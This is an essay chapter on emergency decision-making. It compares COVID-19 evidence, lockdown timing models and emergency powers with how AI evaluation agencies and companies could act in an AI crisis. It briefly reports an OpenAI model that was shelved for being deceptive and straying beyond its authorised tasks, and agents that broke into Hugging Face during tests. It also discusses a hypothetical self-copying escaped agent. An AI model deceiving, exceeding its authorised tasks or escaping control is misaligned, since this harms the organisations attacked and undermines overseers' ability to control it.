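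The procedure was simple enough for doctors on crowded wards. After a patient agreed to join, a doctor entered a few details on a website, which randomly assigned the patient to usual care alone or usual care plus one of several drugs. The researchers then compared how many people in each group had died within 28 days, using data from a short form and NHS records. Because assignment was random, doctors could not steer the sickest patients towards one drug. Several drugs shared a comparison group, and the team could add or drop a drug without starting a new trial. Doctors knew which treatment each patient was receiving, which might bias their judgement of how ill someone looked but would hardly affect a count of deaths.

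| Treatment | Died within 28 days on the drug | Died within 28 days on usual care | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexamethasone, patients on ventilators | 29.3% | 41.4% | Large benefit |
| Dexamethasone, patients on oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% | Benefit |
| Dexamethasone, patients without oxygen | 17.8% | 14.0% | No benefit, possible harm |
| Hydroxychloroquine | 27.0% | 25.0% | No benefit |
| Lopinavir–ritonavir | 23% | 22% | No benefit |
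| Tocilizumab, patients with low oxygen and inflammation | 31% | 35% | Benefit |

The team announced the result for dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, on 16 June 2020, 89 days after enrolling the first patient. NHS England later estimated that the drug had saved 22,000 lives in Britain and a million worldwide by March 2021, though such estimates depend on assumptions about who received it. The negative results were useful too, because doctors in many countries had been giving patients hydroxychloroquine with little evidence that it worked.

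The trial had to be large to detect the benefit. Among patients on oxygen only, the death rates differed by 2.9 percentage points. With 100 patients in each group, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about six points, which would have hidden the benefit. RECOVERY had 3,883 such patients, which reduced the typical chance difference to about 1.5 points. Many researchers elsewhere ran trials that were too small to be conclusive.

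Much of the speed came from earlier investment. Britain already had a publicly funded network of research staff in its hospitals and a national health service with linked records. Regulators and an ethics committee reviewed the plan within days. The chief medical officers then urged hospitals to enrol patients instead of giving them unproven drugs outside a trial. A country without this network could have taken months to find the patients, even with the same plan.

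An AI evaluation agency could prepare in a similar way, with secure computers, agreements with companies and a test plan that needs only the details filled in. Randomisation might help in some emergencies. If an AI-driven attack hits thousands of organisations and experts disagree about two possible repairs, officials could assign the repairs at random and see which works better. This would not work for a single escaped agent, or against an attacker who changes methods before the results come in.

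### What an AI evaluation agency needs

To advise ministers in an AI emergency, an agency needs a secure legal footing, access to unreleased models, enough expert staff, and a clear question to answer. It should assess the danger, leave the decision to ministers, and publish what it safely can. Ministers also need at least one other assessment to compare with the agency's.

Three agencies are the obvious candidates to give expert advice: Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the science department; the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST; and the European Commission's AI Office. The American entries below describe arrangements from 2024 and 2025.

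| Need | UK AISI | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal footing | None of its own | None of its own | Duties under the AI Act |
| Access to unreleased models | Companies choose to give it | Companies choose to give it | Clear for models on the market, disputed before that |
| Staff | More than 100 technical specialists | Much smaller budget than AISI | More than 125 in 2025, most not testing models |
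| Another assessment | Has tested models jointly with the US | Has tested models jointly with the UK | A panel of independent scientists can send alerts |
| Separation from decisions | Good | Good, but it also promotes American industry | Poor, as the Commission also enforces the law |
| Publication | Frequent, at its own discretion | Some evaluations | Limited by business secrecy |
| Stated question | Broad research aims | National security risks | "Systemic risk", as the Act defines it |

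AISI has the strongest technical reputation of the three but a weak legal position. According to the House of Lords Library, one of its teams designs ways to stop AI systems from undermining human control, and another funds research on getting them to follow human intentions. In December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, was considering legislation on specific areas of AI "rather than a big all-encompassing bill". A short law giving the institute its promised statutory footing would fit that approach. The law would have to include a right to examine unreleased models, because an agency that still had to ask permission would be little better off in an emergency.

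The EU has the clearest legal rights. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's threshold for systemic risk. The Commission can also require access to a model to evaluate it, and it has enforcement powers. The dispute over internal models, which the Hugging Face break-in raised, matters a lot because an AI Office that had to wait for a release might learn of an emergency from the company's own announcement.

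CAISI has a different conflict. When the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, it described the new centre as industry's main government contact for testing. It also told CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. One agency can perhaps do both jobs in normal times, but in an emergency its staff might have to tell the president that an American model is dangerous while their colleagues defend the same model abroad.

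The British and American institutes have tested some models together, including OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Joint testing is useful, but two teams that use the same tests can miss the same problem. It would be better for one team to start from the other's conclusion and try to disprove it. In an emergency that lasts hours, a phone call between their senior scientists would be a reasonable substitute.

Ministers can easily get better advice by asking more specific questions. For example, they could ask, "If we leave this model running until Monday, how likely is it to copy itself outside the company's computers, and what evidence would change your mind?" This gives the agency something to assess and makes clear that leaving the model running is a choice, whereas "Is this model dangerous?" is likely to get a vague reply. The agency should also be free to raise questions ministers have not thought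 of. Scotland's COVID-19 advisers gave unrequested advice eight times, on subjects including testing.

### Independence from AI companies

SAGE's scientists mostly worked for universities, and no company controlled who could study the virus. An AI agency has to examine products whose makers control access to them and employ many of the people who understand them. It also recruits from those companies. Geoffrey Irving, for example, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist. Keeping new recruits off cases involving their former employers for a year or two is more sensible than banning such hires, which would leave the agency without the expertise it needs.

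If a company can withdraw from testing, the agency that tests its models has a reason to soften its criticism, even if no one ever mentions the possibility. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this happens. A legal right of access would remove much of the incentive, and public funding would keep the agency from depending on companies for money.

The agency also needs company employees to speak freely. The Associated Press (2026) reported a case that bears on this in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way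 of communicating with METR, the outside evaluation group, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company has legitimate secrets, such as security flaws that an attacker could use, and it may discipline people who handle them carelessly. But its remaining employees have to guess where the limits are, and a cautious one will probably tell an evaluator less, even if OpenAI's account is entirely true.

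Existing protection covers only part of this problem. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company. METR is a private group, so the law does not appear to protect everyday conversations with it. Legislators could let employees share safety information with an official evaluation agency, and with outside evaluators it has approved, even if their contracts forbid it. The agency would then be responsible for keeping that information confidential.

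### Whether independent agencies are too slow

Critics can cite many examples of slow or overcautious experts in the pandemic. American regulators delayed tests that laboratories had developed themselves, and Sweden's health agency wanted firm evidence before recommending strong measures. An AI agency might likewise keep a useful model off the market for months because of a remote danger, or keep testing while an emergency grows.

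However, the pandemic record does not suggest that independence itself was the cause. The approvals for RECOVERY took days, and Britain's independent medicines regulator was the first to approve a COVID-19 vaccine that had completed large trials. Ministers were often slower than their advisers. Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October 2020 that it needed further restrictions, and it introduced its "firebreak" lockdown on 23 October.

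Careful procedure takes time, and the harm from delay depends on how fast the danger grows. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SAGE's modelling group, estimated that reaching a consensus delayed advice by "at most two calendar days". In two days, infections that double every four days increase by about 40%, while an AI agent whose copies double every four hours would have about 4,000 times as many.

An AI agency therefore needs a faster procedure for emergencies. It could be required to give ministers a provisional assessment within an hour of the first call, stating its confidence and the main disagreement among its staff, and a fuller one within a day. The officer on duty should be able to send the provisional assessment without a committee's approval. If the agency misses the deadline, ministers should decide without it.

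Excessive caution is harder to fix with a deadline, because an agency that people blame for disasters but not for delays to useful products will tend to overestimate risks. Keeping the final decision with ministers helps, since they answer both to the people who would lose a service and to those a model might harm. The agency could also publish, after the event, the probabilities it gave. If it repeatedly gives a 30% chance to disasters that almost never happen, ministers will know to discount its warnings.

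## Acting before the evidence is complete

A minister who gets a provisional assessment within an hour will usually have to decide based on what is probable, because proof takes longer. Waiting improves the evidence, but it also makes an exponentially growing threat much harder to stop.

### What a week's delay costs

If infections double every 3.5 days, they double twice in a week, so a government that waits a week faces four times as many. After two weeks it faces 16 times as many. In general:

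growth during a delay = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

The Imperial College London epidemiologist Neil Ferguson put Britain's doubling time in mid-March 2020 at 3.7 to 4.2 days in *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023). At that rate, a week's delay multiplies infections by 3.2 to 3.7.

The same arithmetic suggests that acting a week earlier would have prevented roughly three-quarters of infections. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) found almost exactly the same reduction in England's confirmed cases. Cases grew by about 21% a day at first and by 6% a day once voluntary social distancing took effect, then shrank by about 4% a day under lockdown. The team moved both social distancing and lockdown a week earlier and simulated the epidemic 100,000 times. In the simulations, England had on average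 74% fewer confirmed cases by 1 June and about 34,000 fewer deaths. It also needed 35 days of lockdown, instead of 69, to bring new cases down to the same level.

The shorter lockdown supports Ferguson's argument, in his first statement to the inquiry, that acting early costs the economy no more than acting late, because a government that starts sooner can also stop sooner. Ferguson thought British ministers had missed this lesson when they announced COVID-19 alert levels in May 2020. The criteria for tightening restrictions emphasised the number of cases more than how fast it was growing. A town with 100 new cases a day, doubling every 3.5 days, overtakes a town with a steady 1,000 in under 12 days, so a government that relies on case numbers would tighten restrictions in the wrong town first. Ferguson saw the same flaw in the local restrictions of autumn 2020.

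### Where the figure of 23,000 comes from

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry estimated that locking down one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The estimate comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021), which Ferguson co-authored.

The model divides people into those who can still catch the virus, are incubating it, are infectious, or have recovered or died. It treats age groups, care homes and hospital patients separately. The team fitted the model to each of England's seven NHS regions, using deaths, hospital admissions, bed occupancy, test results and antibody surveys. They then changed the date of the lockdown in the model.

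| Start of lockdown | Deaths in England to 1 July 2020 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| As it happened | 48,600 | |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

In the table, a week's delay multiplies deaths by 2.7, but starting a week earlier divides them by only 1.9. If all deaths followed the simple arithmetic, the two factors would be equal. Knock and colleagues do not explain the difference. The most likely reason is that some deaths hardly depended on the date of the lockdown. Care home residents accounted for 28% of deaths by 1 August, and infections in care homes kept rising after the lockdown had reduced them elsewhere. Arnold and colleagues also warn that care homes had something close to a separate epidemic, which makes their figure of 34,000 less reliable than their estimate of 21,000 fewer deaths in hospitals.

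A rough calculation shows how far this goes towards explaining the gap. Let F be the deaths that timing did not affect, G the other deaths in the actual first wave, and k the growth in a week:

- F + G = 48,600
- F + G/k = 25,600
- F + Gk = 132,800

The solution is k ≈ 3.7, G ≈ 31,600 and F ≈ 17,000. Growth of 3.7 times a week means a doubling time of about 3.7 days, which is within Ferguson's range. An earlier lockdown would then have prevented 73% of the deaths that depended on timing, or just under half of all deaths. The intervals in the table are wide, so the estimate of F is only rough.

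### Criticisms of the estimate

Ed Humpherson, head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, objected to the claim in the inquiry's executive summary that modelling had "established" the reduction in deaths. He did so in a February 2026 letter to the inquiry, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. If the 48,600 deaths are taken as fixed, the model's interval runs from about 10,000 to 33,000 fewer deaths, and that range doesn't include uncertainty about the model's assumptions.

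Humpherson's other point matters more for policy. Ferguson had confirmed that the team moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier as well as the lockdown, so the 23,000 cannot all be attributed to an earlier lockdown order. At Arnold and colleagues' growth rates, removing a week in which cases grew by 21% a day cuts the epidemic by about three-quarters, while removing a week of voluntary distancing, in which they grew by 6% a day, cuts it by only a little over a third.

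In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive. He stood by the conclusion that the lockdown came a week too late, because Hallett had drawn it from all the evidence and had used the model as an illustration. Two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, went further than the regulator and accused the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. Their criticism is fair of the executive summary but not of the main report, which was worded more carefully.

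Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, criticise the epidemic models, most of which allowed for differences in contact between age groups but otherwise treated people as much alike. People with the most contacts or the least resistance tend to catch a virus first, and once they are immune it spreads more slowly among everyone else. In the team's version, the reproduction number falls in proportion to S^λ, where S is the share of people still susceptible and λ is larger when people differ more. The variation in official British models corresponded to a λ of about 1.2, whereas one estimate for England and Scotland was 2.9. For a virus with an initial reproduction number of 3 and no countermeasures, their formula implies that 88% of people eventually catch it if λ is 1.2, and 51% if λ is 2.9.

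This objection is serious for forecasts of an uncontrolled epidemic, but weaker against the 23,000 figure. If a tenth of the population had already been infected and λ were 2.9, the reproduction number would fall from 2.8, Knock and colleagues' initial estimate, to about 2.1. The epidemic would still be growing fast, so a week would still matter a great deal.

Knock and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model infections caught in hospital separately, and this omission is more relevant. Wood and colleagues cite a study finding that such infections made up around 60% of serious cases in Scotland at their peak. With an earlier lockdown, fewer infected people would have gone to hospital, but the lockdown would not have stopped the virus from spreading between wards once it was there.

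### The fire-service rule

Sweden's COVID-19 commission reached a similar conclusion about early action without relying on a model. It appealed to the precautionary principle, under which decision-makers act against a serious threat before they have complete information and adjust later. It gave the example of fire and rescue services, which send enough crews for a fairly major incident and stand some down if they are not needed. If a service sent one engine and waited for its report before sending more, fires would destroy more buildings.

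The commission's most persuasive evidence is that the Swedish government was already acting before the evidence was complete in economic policy. On 10 March 2020 the Public Health Agency raised its assessment of the risk of community transmission from moderate to very high. The government agreed its first emergency budget the next day, and more soon after. The commission judged this strategy correct even though some of the money went to the wrong businesses and people.

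In disease control, Swedish officials wanted evidence before they acted. Swedish law requires disease control measures to be proportionate and based on "science and proven experience", but nobody can have much of either when a virus is new. Sweden did not lower the limit on public gatherings to 50 people until 29 March, which the commission found remarkable. Missing legal authority explains part of the delay, but not all of the difference in attitude.

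The comparison is a little unfair to the health officials, because a finance ministry can leave money unspent, as Sweden's did with about half of its pandemic funds, while a restaurant cannot get back the customers it lost during a needless closure. It is reasonable to want better evidence before closing restaurants, but much less reasonable to want it before asking people who have just returned from skiing in northern Italy to stay at home for a week.

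### The dispute over lockdowns

Starting early helps only if the measures work, and some economists think compulsory ones had little effect. Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2023), in *Did Lockdowns Work?*, searched 19,646 studies and combined estimates from 22. Studies that scored the overall strictness of each government's rules implied that the average lockdown in Europe and the United States in spring 2020 reduced COVID-19 deaths by 3.2%, or about 6,000 deaths in Europe. The estimate for stay-at-home orders alone was 2.0%. Adding up the effects of specific measures, such as closing businesses, gave an estimate of 10.7%, or about 23,000 deaths in Europe.

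Ferguson and colleagues estimated in 2020 that restrictions averted 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries, and Ferguson told the inquiry that later work had not changed the estimate much. Most of the large gap between this estimate and that of Herby and colleagues comes from what each team compared lockdowns with. The 3.1 million figure does not separate the effect of restrictions from that of precautions people would have taken anyway. Herby and colleagues compared strict governments with the most lenient ones in spring 2020, whose citizens were already distancing voluntarily. Both teams could be roughly right about their own comparison, but a minister deciding whether to make advice compulsory needs the comparison with lenient governments.

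There is good evidence that people changed their behaviour substantially without being ordered to. Herby and colleagues note that influenza disappeared from Denmark, Norway and Sweden at the same time in March 2020, although the three governments had very different rules. Wood and colleagues add that when cases rise, a lockdown begins and cases then fall, this does not prove that the lockdown caused the fall. Governments lock down as a last resort, while cases are still rising, and every wave falls eventually. Deaths can also keep rising for weeks after infections have peaked. In an earlier analysis, Wood worked backwards from daily deaths and found that infections in Britain appeared to have peaked well before the lockdown. Knock and colleagues disagree, and estimate that only national lockdowns consistently brought the reproduction number below one.

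The figure of 3.2% has several weaknesses of its own:

- **Definition.** Herby and colleagues count any compulsory measure as a lockdown, even a mask mandate. Responding to an earlier version in 2022, Ferguson pointed out that Britain would by this definition have been in lockdown continuously since March 2020.
- **Cause and effect.** Governments with worse outbreaks tend to impose stricter rules, which can make an effective measure look useless. Comparing changes over time within each place reduces this problem but does not remove it.
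- **Selection.** The team excluded studies based on models, those covering few places, and those that compare a country with a weighted blend of similar ones. It defends these choices at length. After screening, 32 studies qualified, but only 22 had estimates that the team could convert to a common measure.
- **Timing.** The team also left out studies comparing early lockdowns with late ones. Its average therefore cannot show whether starting a week sooner would have helped.

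Two of the study's three authors had already written from a free-market standpoint, and a free-market think tank published it. Members of New Zealand's elimination team similarly later evaluated elimination. But one finding in the think-tank study supports the Swedish commission. Sweden's excess deaths that spring occurred mainly in regions whose winter holidays fell in the last week of February, when skiers were bringing the virus home from the Alps.

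The dispute is mostly about compulsion. If people respond strongly to advice, a government gains just as much by advising them a week earlier as by compelling them. Hallett argues in *Module 2 Report* that introducing the 16 March restrictions sooner would at least have given ministers time to see whether they were working before ordering a lockdown.

### A rule for acting or waiting

Ferguson told the inquiry that in early 2020 nobody in the British system formally compared the costs of over-reacting and under-reacting. A simple version of that comparison fits on one page. It needs four quantities, all in the same units, such as billions of pounds or years of life:

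- **p** is the probability that the threat is real.
- **C** is the cost of acting now if the threat turns out to be false.
- **L_early** is the total loss if the threat is real and the government acts now, including the cost of its measures.
- **L_late** is the total loss if the threat is real and the government waits for confirmation before acting.

A government that acts now pays C if the alarm is false and L_early if it is real, so its expected loss is (1−p)C + pL_early. A government that waits loses nothing if the alarm is false and L_late if it is real, so its expected loss is pL_late. Acting now is better when the first sum is smaller, which simplifies to:

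(1−p)C < p(L_late − L_early)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the threat is real, acting on a false alarm causes a loss of 2 (C), and waiting when the threat is real adds 30 to the loss (L_late − L_early). The expected loss from a false alarm is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the expected added loss from waiting is 0.1 × 30 = 3, so the government should act even though the threat is probably not real. The break-even probability is C ÷ (C + L_late − L_early) = 2 ÷ 32, or 6.25%, and the government should act whenever the probability of a real threat is above that.

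Exponential growth enters through L_late. Suppose the loss is 10 if the government acts now and doubles every 3.5 days.

| Time until confirmation | L_late | Extra loss from waiting | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 days | 20 | 10 | 16.7% |
| 7 days | 40 | 30 | 6.3% |
| 10.5 days | 80 | 70 | 2.8% |
| 14 days | 160 | 150 | 1.3% |

When confirmation takes longer, weaker evidence is enough to justify acting without it. Faster testing therefore lets a government require stronger evidence before imposing restrictions and still impose them sooner.

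The answer also depends heavily on how well the measure works. If acting early prevented only half of the extra loss of 30, the break-even probability would rise to 11.8%, and a government facing a 10% chance should wait. If it prevented just 3.2% of a loss of 40, the break-even probability would be about 61%. A minister who believes Herby and colleagues should therefore demand far more evidence before a lockdown than one who believes Knock and colleagues.

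C, the cost of a false alarm, is hard to estimate for a lockdown, and people often use the total cost of the measures instead. Wood and colleagues estimate that Britain's measures cost at least a trillion pounds and could have saved at most three million years of life. That is over £300,000 for each year of life, more than ten times what the NHS normally accepts for a new drug. But they acknowledge that some of the economic damage would have happened under any response. And if the virus had turned out to be mild, ministers could have lifted the restrictions within weeks, at a small fraction of the total cost.

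### How false alarms use up trust

A government that follows the rule will often look foolish. Suppose each alarm has a 10% chance of being real. Over ten alarms, the government would on average lose 18 by responding to nine false ones and save 30 by responding to the real one, so acting every time is the right policy on average. But there is a 59% chance that the first five alarms are all false, in which case many voters will have concluded that the government panics easily.

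A false alarm raises C for the next alarm, since people resent new restrictions more and officials have to spend more on persuading or compensating them. Suppose each false alarm raises C by half, from 2 to 3 and then to 4.5. The break-even probability then rises from 6.3% to 9.1% and then to 13%. If the threat has a 10% chance of being real each time, the government should act on the first two alarms but not the third. False alarms can also reduce the benefit of acting, because warnings prevent less harm when people ignore them.

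Governments can limit this damage by choosing first steps that are easy to reverse and announcing in advance when they will lift them. The fire-service rule works largely because an unneeded engine is back at its station within the hour. Publishing the probability along with the warning also helps, because a government that announced a one-in-ten chance has not been proved wrong if nothing happens.

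### Safety tiers for AI models

Many frontier AI companies have written policies that settle in advance how they will act on incomplete evidence. In such a policy, a company lists dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, sets thresholds for each, and states which safeguards it will add when a model reaches them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* traces the idea to 2023 and cites Holden Karnofsky's term for it, "if-then commitments". The main attraction of these commitments is that people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does.

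Anthropic's use of its policy in May 2025 resembles the Swedish commission's principle. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes how the company switched on the next tier of safeguards because it could not clearly rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. These safeguards made the model's weights harder to steal and its restrictions harder to get round. They caused little disruption because customers could still use the model, so even a small probability that it had crossed the threshold justified them.

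The paper matches such policies to the four phases of China's emergency system.

| Phase in China | What a company or regulator could do |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Set thresholds and the safeguards each one requires |
| Monitoring and early warning | Test models at fixed intervals, watch for suspicious use |
| Response and rescue | Restrict or suspend the model, report to the authorities |
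| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate without assigning blame, revise the thresholds |

The match is closest in the first two phases. China's emergency guide for AI services also has four levels, but these grade the severity of an incident that has already happened, whereas safety tiers depend on what a model could do, so the two would complement each other. The match is only a proposal so far. The paper recommends that Chinese regulators require these policies, and none of the three Chinese companies that promised in May 2024 to publish one had done so. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI comes close, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks.

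A yellow line needs to be far enough below the red one to leave time to build safeguards. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months, on some reliable measure, and new safeguards take eight months to build. The company would have to start when the ability was at a quarter of the dangerous level. Starting at the red line would repeat the mistake of tying restrictions to the number of cases. The European code of practice deals with this by calling for companies to define at least one tier that no current model has reached and to estimate when their models will reach it.

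The biggest weakness of a voluntary tier is that the company can rewrite it when keeping it would hurt the business. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, meaning that one company gains little by stopping if its competitors carry on. That reasoning is understandable, but a trigger gives the public little protection if the company can remove it when it is about to be met. This is a good argument for putting the most important thresholds into law.

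### Holding back Mythos and Astra

In April 2026, Anthropic delayed the wider release of its model Claude Mythos Preview on incomplete evidence. Citing a leap in the model's ability to hack, it gave access only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

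The review supports Anthropic's decision reasonably well. A model that is much better at exploiting known flaws is dangerous while many organisations have yet to repair them, and a delay gives them time to do so. The restriction was also temporary. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic came close to following the fire-service rule, responding strongly at first and relaxing the restriction about two months later. The restriction mainly disadvantaged organisations outside the selected group, which had to wait for a tool that could have helped them defend themselves.

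OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited only a few weeks for a new flagship.

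Shelving a release is a small loss compared with even a modest chance of serious harm, but it protects only against harm from customers' use of a model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests. A company that finds a model deceptive should therefore restrict the model's internal use as well.

### Where exponential reasoning fails for AI

The argument for haste depends on harm that multiplies, and many AI incidents do not work that way.

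| How the harm grows | Example | Cost of waiting another week |
|---|---|---|
| It multiplies | An agent keeps copying itself | Many times the original harm, until it runs out of computers |
| It accumulates steadily | A faulty model wrongly rejects benefit claims | One more week of wrong rejections |
| It happens once | A model gives someone a usable weapon design | Everything, if the attack falls in that week, and otherwise little |
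| It has not started | A company keeps a dangerous model switched off | Little, unless someone steals it |

Harm can multiply only for a while. An AI agent whose copies double every four hours would in theory go from one copy to a million in 80 hours, but it would probably run out of machines it could reach well before then. Officials should estimate how many machines such an agent could reach before they use its doubling time to justify drastic action.

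Harm does not necessarily grow as fast as models' capabilities. If models' hacking scores double in a few months, a law passed a month late will not necessarily allow twice as many attacks, because defenders use the same models and an ability causes no harm until someone uses it. Rapid progress is a good reason to prepare safeguards early, but a minister cannot infer from it how much harm would result from waiting another week for evidence.

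Nobody can estimate p for an AI emergency from past cases. In the example with C at 2 and an extra loss of 30, an expert who thinks p is 1% should advise waiting, and one who thinks it is 20% should advise acting. More discussion may not resolve their disagreement in time. But if the government finds a first step with C at 0.2, such as cutting one agent's internet access while leaving the rest of the service running, the break-even probability falls to about 0.7%, and both experts should support that step.

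Very large losses cause the opposite problem. If someone uses human extinction as L_late, the loss from acting too late, then almost any probability above zero appears to justify almost any measure, including shutting down systems that hospitals need. The rule is only useful if officials have some evidence for their estimate of p and count the harm their measures could do as carefully as the harm they are trying to prevent.

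## Emergency powers and their limits

Ministers need legal authority to act on incomplete evidence. During the pandemic, some governments lacked that authority when they needed it, while others used broad powers with little scrutiny. The United States had both problems with AI in June 2026. It used an export law to force two models offline because it lacked a more suitable power, and it gave the developer little explanation.

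### Powers that arrived too late

Sweden's constitution provides for emergency rule in wartime but not in a peacetime crisis, so ministers needed an ordinary law for each kind of restriction. The Public Order Act let them limit attendance at concerts, demonstrations and other public events, but not at gyms or shopping centres. In April 2020 parliament gave the government a temporary power to close such places, which expired unused at the end of June. When the second wave came that autumn, ministers cut the limit for public events to eight people but still could not restrict crowding in gyms. A pandemic law that let them do so took effect on 10 January 2021, almost a year after Sweden's first case.

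Nobody can say how many lives an earlier law would have saved. The government had the power in the spring and chose not to use it, so the missing law is only part of the explanation. But ministers had a fairly quiet summer to prepare a replacement, and parliament could have debated its limits more carefully in July than during a wave of infections.

New Zealand's High Court ruled in August 2020 that the government had no legal basis for requiring people to stay at home during the first nine days of the lockdown. The court also considered the requirement necessary and proportionate, so the problem was the missing legal basis, not the policy itself. Denmark's order to kill healthy mink also lacked a legal basis, but the results were worse because no later law could undo the killing.

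### Powers with weak checks

In England, ministers had the power to act, but Parliament had little chance to question how they used it. The lockdown regulations took effect on 26 March 2020, just after MPs had left for their Easter break, and the House of Commons did not debate them until 4 May, 39 days later. This was lawful, because in urgent cases ministers can make public health rules first and seek approval afterwards. Parliament passed a separate law, the Coronavirus Act, in less than a week, and police officers and prosecutors struggled to apply it. The Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first 44 completed cases under the Act and found that every charge was wrong.

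Some governments avoided their parliaments. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) describes how Serbia banned gatherings of more than 100 people and then argued that parliament could not meet, so parliament never confirmed the state of emergency as the constitution required. Thailand's government refused its parliament an extraordinary session. Courts in Bangladesh and Nigeria suspended their work, which made it harder to challenge government orders. *Pandemocracy in Europe*, a book of case studies from seven countries, raises similar concerns about rule by decree.

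### What the reviews recommend

Hallett wants stronger parliamentary scrutiny of emergency powers in all four parts of the UK, with time limits and regular reports on how ministers have used them. New Zealand's royal commission, whose recommendations Baker and colleagues reproduce, calls for a permanent pandemic law that sets out the strongest powers in advance, including restrictions on movement and vaccine requirements. The law would state what triggers each power, who may use it and who is exempt. Ministers would have to choose the least restrictive measure that works, explain why any limit on people's rights is necessary, and weigh social and economic effects along with health advice.

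Bjørnskov and Voigt add that laws passed under a state of emergency should lapse when it ends, unless parliament passes them again in the normal way. They also suggest letting courts review the government's conduct afterwards, though they admit that experience with such reviews is mixed.

Britain already has a law with most of these safeguards. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security. The regulations must be proportionate, and they lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days even if approved. Ministers have never used these powers. In 2020 they relied on public health law, which had weaker checks, and the 2004 Act can be used only where other powers may not be enough. A new AI law should have safeguards at least as strong as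 those in the 2004 Act, because ministers will probably use whichever law is easier to use.

### Whether emergency powers invite misuse

By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half the world's total, had declared a state of emergency over COVID-19. Bjørnskov and Voigt tested whether the disease or the appeal of extra power better explained which governments did so. They scored constitutions from 0 to 1 on how much an emergency benefits the executive, for example by letting it suspend rights, dissolve parliament or censor the press. A separate score measured how easily the executive could declare one. They then followed up to 158 countries day by day until each declared an emergency, controlling for income, population, hospital beds, the rule of law and press freedom.

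Governments were more likely to declare an emergency if they would gain more power from it. The severity of the epidemic also mattered a great deal. The researchers conclude that "the severity of the epidemic is irrelevant", but their own estimates imply that each doubling of recorded infections roughly doubled the odds that a government would declare an emergency on a given day. An extra 0.1 on the benefits score, which measures the power a government would gain, had a similar effect. A country that goes from 10 cases to 10,000 has about ten doublings.

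The evidence on the press is also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The researchers counted 132 acts against journalists, such as arrests, bans on reporting and new laws against "fake news". Governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely to act against journalists than those that had not. Among autocracies, however, 52% of those whose constitutions offered large emergency benefits had arrested journalists, compared with 16% of those offering few. The researchers found no such clear difference among democracies.

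A government can also avoid the limits on a state of emergency by using other powers, such as decrees. Among democracies whose constitutions gave governments few benefits for declaring an emergency, 79% of those with weak decree powers declared one, compared with 41% of those with strong decree powers. India imposed a strict national lockdown by decree without declaring an emergency or involving parliament. Counting declarations therefore misses some of the governments that acted with the fewest checks.

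In an earlier analysis, the same researchers examined natural disasters in up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011. After allowing for the number of people each disaster affected, they found that more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency, especially the power to suspend rights. But the pattern was much the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency. If using the powers had caused more deaths, the pattern should have been stronger after a declaration. Constitutions that favour the executive may be more common in countries that handle disasters badly for other reasons.

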